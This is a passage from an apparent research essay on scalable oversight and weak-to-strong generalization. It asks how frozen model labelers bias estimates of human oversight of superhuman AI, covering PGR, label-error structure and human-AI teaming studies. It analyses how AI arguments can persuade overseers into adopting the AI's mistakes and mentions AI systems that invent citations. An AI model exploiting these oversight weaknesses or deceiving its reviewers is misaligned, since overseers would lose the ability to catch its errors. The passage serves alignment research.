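for any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1. In other words, splitting one belief into two more precise ones must never raise the average loss.

A reviewer who approves answers too readily violates this condition. Suppose each answer in a batch has a 20% chance of being correct, and the reviewer approves any answer with at least a 30% chance. Without a critique, the reviewer rejects the whole batch and is wrong about 20% of it. An accurate critique then divides the batch into two equal groups, one with no correct answers and one in which 40% are correct. The reviewer now approves the second group and is wrong about 60% of it, so the critique raises the error rate for the whole batch from 20% to 30%.

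Overreacting to information has the same effect. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example that fits code review. Approving a sound program gains 20, approving a faulty one loses 30, and rejecting a program gains nothing, so a reviewer should approve only if the chance that the program is sound exceeds 60%. The chance starts at 50%, and a check either finds a fatal flaw or gives mild reassurance that should raise it to about 56%. A reviewer who raises it to 62.5% will approve every program that passes the check and lose about 1.7 per program on average.

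Underreacting to evidence is safer than overreacting to it. A reviewer who updates too little may waste some of the evidence but, on average, never does worse than with none. The pessimism argument requires only that help not make an overseer worse on average, because it compares an overseer who has help with one who has none. The argument therefore holds for overseers who trust their sources too little, but can fail for those who trust them too much.

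Even cautious experts can fail to benefit from a good AI system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although seeing the patient's clinical history did. Very confident predictions improved accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it.

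The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which would have been harmless on its own. They did more damage by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and an AI start from even odds, and each estimates an 80% chance of disease based only on the same shadow on an X-ray. The chance is still 80%, but someone who counts the two estimates as separate evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and arrives at 94%. An overseer and an AI assistant that have read the same mistaken web page could become overconfident in the same way.

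Reliable probabilities from both sides don't solve this problem. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg consider people and AI systems that are calibrated, meaning that when they give cases an 80% chance of being positive, 80% of those cases are. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate participant, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. To avoid this, an overseer also has to know how the participants' errors are related.

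Overseers tend to judge quality by simpler signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

People may also be unable to return to their original verdict, because someone convinced by an argument no longer thinks that verdict is better. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters were significantly less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict with evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score, but not when they saw the verdict alone. Recchia and colleagues likewise conclude that helping judges who can see the output of a mostly correct AI isn't trivial.

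An organization can restore some free disposal by changing its procedure. It could record a reviewer's verdict before showing them the AI's argument, and accept the revised verdict only for the kinds of item where revisions have tended to help. Agarwal and colleagues recommend something similar for radiology. They would assign most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. But such rules have to be based on past cases with known answers. Feedback could also teach people when to trust an AI system, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) treats human learning as central to making a human–AI team perform better than either the human or the AI alone.

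The argument that frozen labelers make oversight look too hard is most convincing for sources that overseers can read correctly, such as test results, and least convincing for arguments from the system under review.

### Leike's guesses about the missing part

If the argument holds, we want to know how much the frozen labeler leaves out. Jan Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives rough numbers, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective pretraining compute. Leike's target was to align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, whereas the post places superintelligence at more than ten.

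Leike guessed that ordinary weak-to-strong generalization might cover one of the four, and that another one or two would come from judging work being easier than producing it. That would leave one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques. Leike called the figure of four a "rough educated guess" with sizeable error bars, and his breakdown of it is also a guess.

The post supports this with one observation from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The gap between how well OpenAI's workers could write answers and how well they could judge them was equivalent to about two or three orders of magnitude of compute. But those workers were judging responses to ordinary requests, and the gap could shrink on work they don't understand.

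The standard experiments measure only the first of Leike's contributions. In the language tasks, for example, supervisor and student both judge proposed answers, so the results don't measure how much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one. If Leike's guesses were right, these experiments would capture about a quarter of the distance to the target on a logarithmic scale, and would make oversight as a whole look much harder than it is.

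But the contributions may not be additive. If AI help makes the overseer's remaining mistakes resemble the student's, the student will correct fewer of them. Leike also warns that models have uneven skills. By the time a model outperforms human researchers at every relevant task, it may be far beyond them at many, and so more than four orders of magnitude away.

### No opponent and an answer key

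Frozen labelers also have an advantage that a human overseer would lack, because nobody tries to mislead them. In the earlier approval example, polished errors misled the human evaluator.

The other advantage is that Burns and colleagues trained each weak supervisor on correct labels for the task it would supervise. In the chess experiments, they trained the small model, a weak player, on 50,000 puzzles with the best move given, and then had it label another 50,000 from the same source.

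People overseeing superhuman work would have no such answer key. Suppose reviewers have to decide whether million-line programs are safe to run. They could practice on short programs with known bugs, but the long ones might fail dangerously because their parts interact in ways that don't occur in short programs. To match the small model's preparation, the reviewers would need correct verdicts on thousands of million-line programs.

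This also weakens the assumption that the person and the small model start with equal skill. Researchers can match them on questions with known answers, for example at 60% accuracy, but the match may not hold for questions nobody can check. The model scored 60% on items like those it was trained on, and the person's accuracy could fall on unfamiliar work without anyone noticing.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested what happens when weak supervisors label data unlike their training data. With ordinary training, the student often did worse than its weak supervisors, which makes PGR negative.

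The researchers' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. Training begins with items on which all the supervisors agree. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. This is encouraging for teams of overseers with different backgrounds, but agreement is a poor guide if the overseers all share a misconception.

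### Equal accuracy, different students

The pessimism argument also assumes that better labels make a better student, which is not always true. In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no items in ten topics of 100, and a student learns one rule per topic by following the majority of the labels. One labeler gets 30% of the items wrong at random. About 70 labels in each topic are right, so the student learns all ten rules and scores 100%. Another labeler gets 10% wrong, but those errors cover an entire topic, so a student trained on its labels learns nine rules correctly and scores 90%.

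Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in an appendix to their paper. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a mid-sized language model computes for questions in SciQ, a science dataset. Each weak supervisor saw only some of these numbers, while the student saw all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's judgments, including its mistakes. The student improved little on its supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy exactly. Trained on these, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

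A third version added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student reached roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the errors were added. It learned to ignore the random errors but still reproduced the predictable ones.

The researchers also varied which items were mislabeled in their ordinary language tasks, while holding the error rate at the weak model's level. In different versions, the wrong labels fell on random items, the longest items, the shortest items, the items the strong ceiling model was least sure about, or the items it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between versions. When the wrong labels fell on the longest items, the student picked up the pattern quickly. When they were random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

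In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence stating the weak model's verdict to each item. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. A training method that works well with one supervisor can therefore fail almost completely with another of the same accuracy.

These tests don't establish how students would respond to human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that random errors, despite giving good results, are a poor model of human ones. A person's momentary slips may be close to random, but a shared misconception is not, and a student trained on human writing may copy it easily.

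Collecting more labels wouldn't necessarily help. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the student's performance approaches the weak supervisor's as the data grows, unless something constrains the training. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyze a statistical model in which the weak labels are biased. Training on those labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model refines them first. An idealized procedure could remove the error in the statistical model, but the researchers note that it may be impractical for real tasks.

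Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn the point into an exact formula for a simple kind of student. They divide a supervisor's squared error into a part I that the student inherits and a part F that it filters out because it cannot represent it. If A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, then

supervisor's error = I + F

student's error = A + I

The student beats its supervisor only if F is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors have the same average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if the supervisors' error consisted of parts of size 1 and 4, and A were 2. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it inherited the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherited the larger.

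Li and Cai also simulated a collection of supervisors and ranked them twice, by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the rankings was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. Data without correct labels also isn't enough to tell which supervisor is more valuable. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other.

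The formula applies to students that learn linearly, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, and all the experiments are synthetic. We therefore can't infer from this work how large the effect is when researchers fine-tune a whole language model. But together with the tests by Burns and colleagues, these results are enough to reject the assumption that a more accurate overseer always produces a better student.

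### Fewer mistakes, more of them shared

AI assistance could produce this kind of trade. In the human study in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an AI model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern, but they also missed the accuracy gain, scoring only 35.8% on the questions the model got right.

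Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an unaided reviewer is wrong on 30% of those 80 and 30% of the other 20. The reviewer makes 24 mistakes on the first group and 6 on the second. With help, the reviewer makes only 8 mistakes on the first group but still makes 6 on the second. The total drops from 30 mistakes to 14, but the share made on questions the AI got wrong rises from 20% to 43%. If the reviewer also accepts 6 more of the AI's wrong answers, the total is 20, and 60% of the mistakes are on questions the AI got wrong.

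A student that shares the AI's false beliefs would probably find the unaided reviewer's 24 other mistakes easier to overcome. So halving the number of mistakes in the labels may not halve the student's errors, though this doesn't make unaided labels better overall.

Other kinds of help do the opposite, removing systematic errors and leaving the scattered ones, which is what a student needs. A test suite can expose the same bug in 50 programs, and an overseer who discovers that a system invents citations can correct every affected label.

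In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that students overfit to their supervisors' wrong labels, but that simply filtering those labels out could lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that the student generalized poorly to hard ones. Their two-stage method, which improves both labels and questions, reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of up to 100% with some models on mathematics.

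### A better student with a lower PGR

The usual score can fall even when better oversight improves the student. Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of test items right, its student gets 75%, and the strong model's ceiling is 90%. Tools and training then raise the supervisor's accuracy to 80%, and a new student trained on its labels scores 84%.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
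| Before | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15/30 = 0.5 |
| After | 80% | 84% | 90% | 4/10 = 0.4 |

PGR has fallen even though the student now makes 16 mistakes per 100 items instead of 25, because PGR doesn't count improvements in the supervisor. The student would have needed to score 85% to keep PGR at 0.5.

Researchers can avoid the fall by using the original supervisor as the baseline for both students, as Lang and colleagues did in their debate experiment. The second student's PGR would then be (84 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.8 instead of 0.4, reflecting the combined effect of better labels and generalization. Because PGR depends on the choice of baseline, comparisons between frozen and adaptive overseers should also report the student's accuracy and use the same ceiling and test items.

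PGR also ignores what else developers could have done with their correct labels. In the standard pipeline, those that train the weak supervisor could have trained the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses a second measure, the outperforming ratio, to make that comparison:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the limited correct labels / error of the student trained on weak labels

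where both errors exclude whatever no model could avoid. If they are 12% and 16%, the ratio is 0.75, and the developer would do better to use the correct labels directly. For human oversight, the corresponding choice is whether to spend a budget on a few thoroughly investigated answers or on many quick verdicts. A high PGR for the quick verdicts wouldn't settle it.

### The direction of each bias

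The table lists differences between a frozen labeler and a human overseer and shows whether leaving each one out of an experiment probably makes oversight look too hard or too easy.

| Difference | Effect of leaving it out | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort | Pessimistic | The overseer must know enough for more time to help, and must spend it on the right items. Otherwise the effect is close to zero. |
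| Tools | Pessimistic | The tool must return evidence that the overseer can interpret and the AI can't easily influence. |
| AI help | Either | Pessimistic if the overseer can check what the AI says, optimistic if the overseer adopts its mistakes. |
| Choice of items | Mostly pessimistic | The overseer must still beat guessing on the informative items, which are often the hardest. |
| Learning | Either | Pessimistic if feedback exposes mistakes, optimistic if the overseer grows complacent or drifts toward the AI's standards. |
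| Being persuaded | Optimistic | The AI must be able to influence what the overseer reads, and the overseer must lack an independent check. |
| No correct labels for the task | Optimistic | The real task must differ from those on which the overseer could practice. |
| Errors that are easy to imitate | Optimistic | The student must be able to predict human mistakes better than a small model's. |

Most of the pessimistic biases affect label accuracy, which effort, tools and checkable help can improve. The bias in the last row affects how far a student outperforms its labels, and assistance that spreads the AI's own mistakes has a similar effect. Frozen labelers therefore probably understate how accurate a well-equipped overseer's labels would be, at least on work that can be checked, and overstate how far a student would outperform those labels.

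PGR captures only that second quantity, so published PGRs are more likely to overestimate than underestimate PGR with human overseers. Forecasts of the student's final accuracy could be off in either direction. For a program that reviewers can test thoroughly, the gain in label accuracy should outweigh the loss in generalization, so results from a frozen labeler would make oversight look too hard. For a research plan that reviewers can judge only by reading the AI's own explanation, there may be little gain in accuracy to offset the loss, and the same results would make oversight look too easy.
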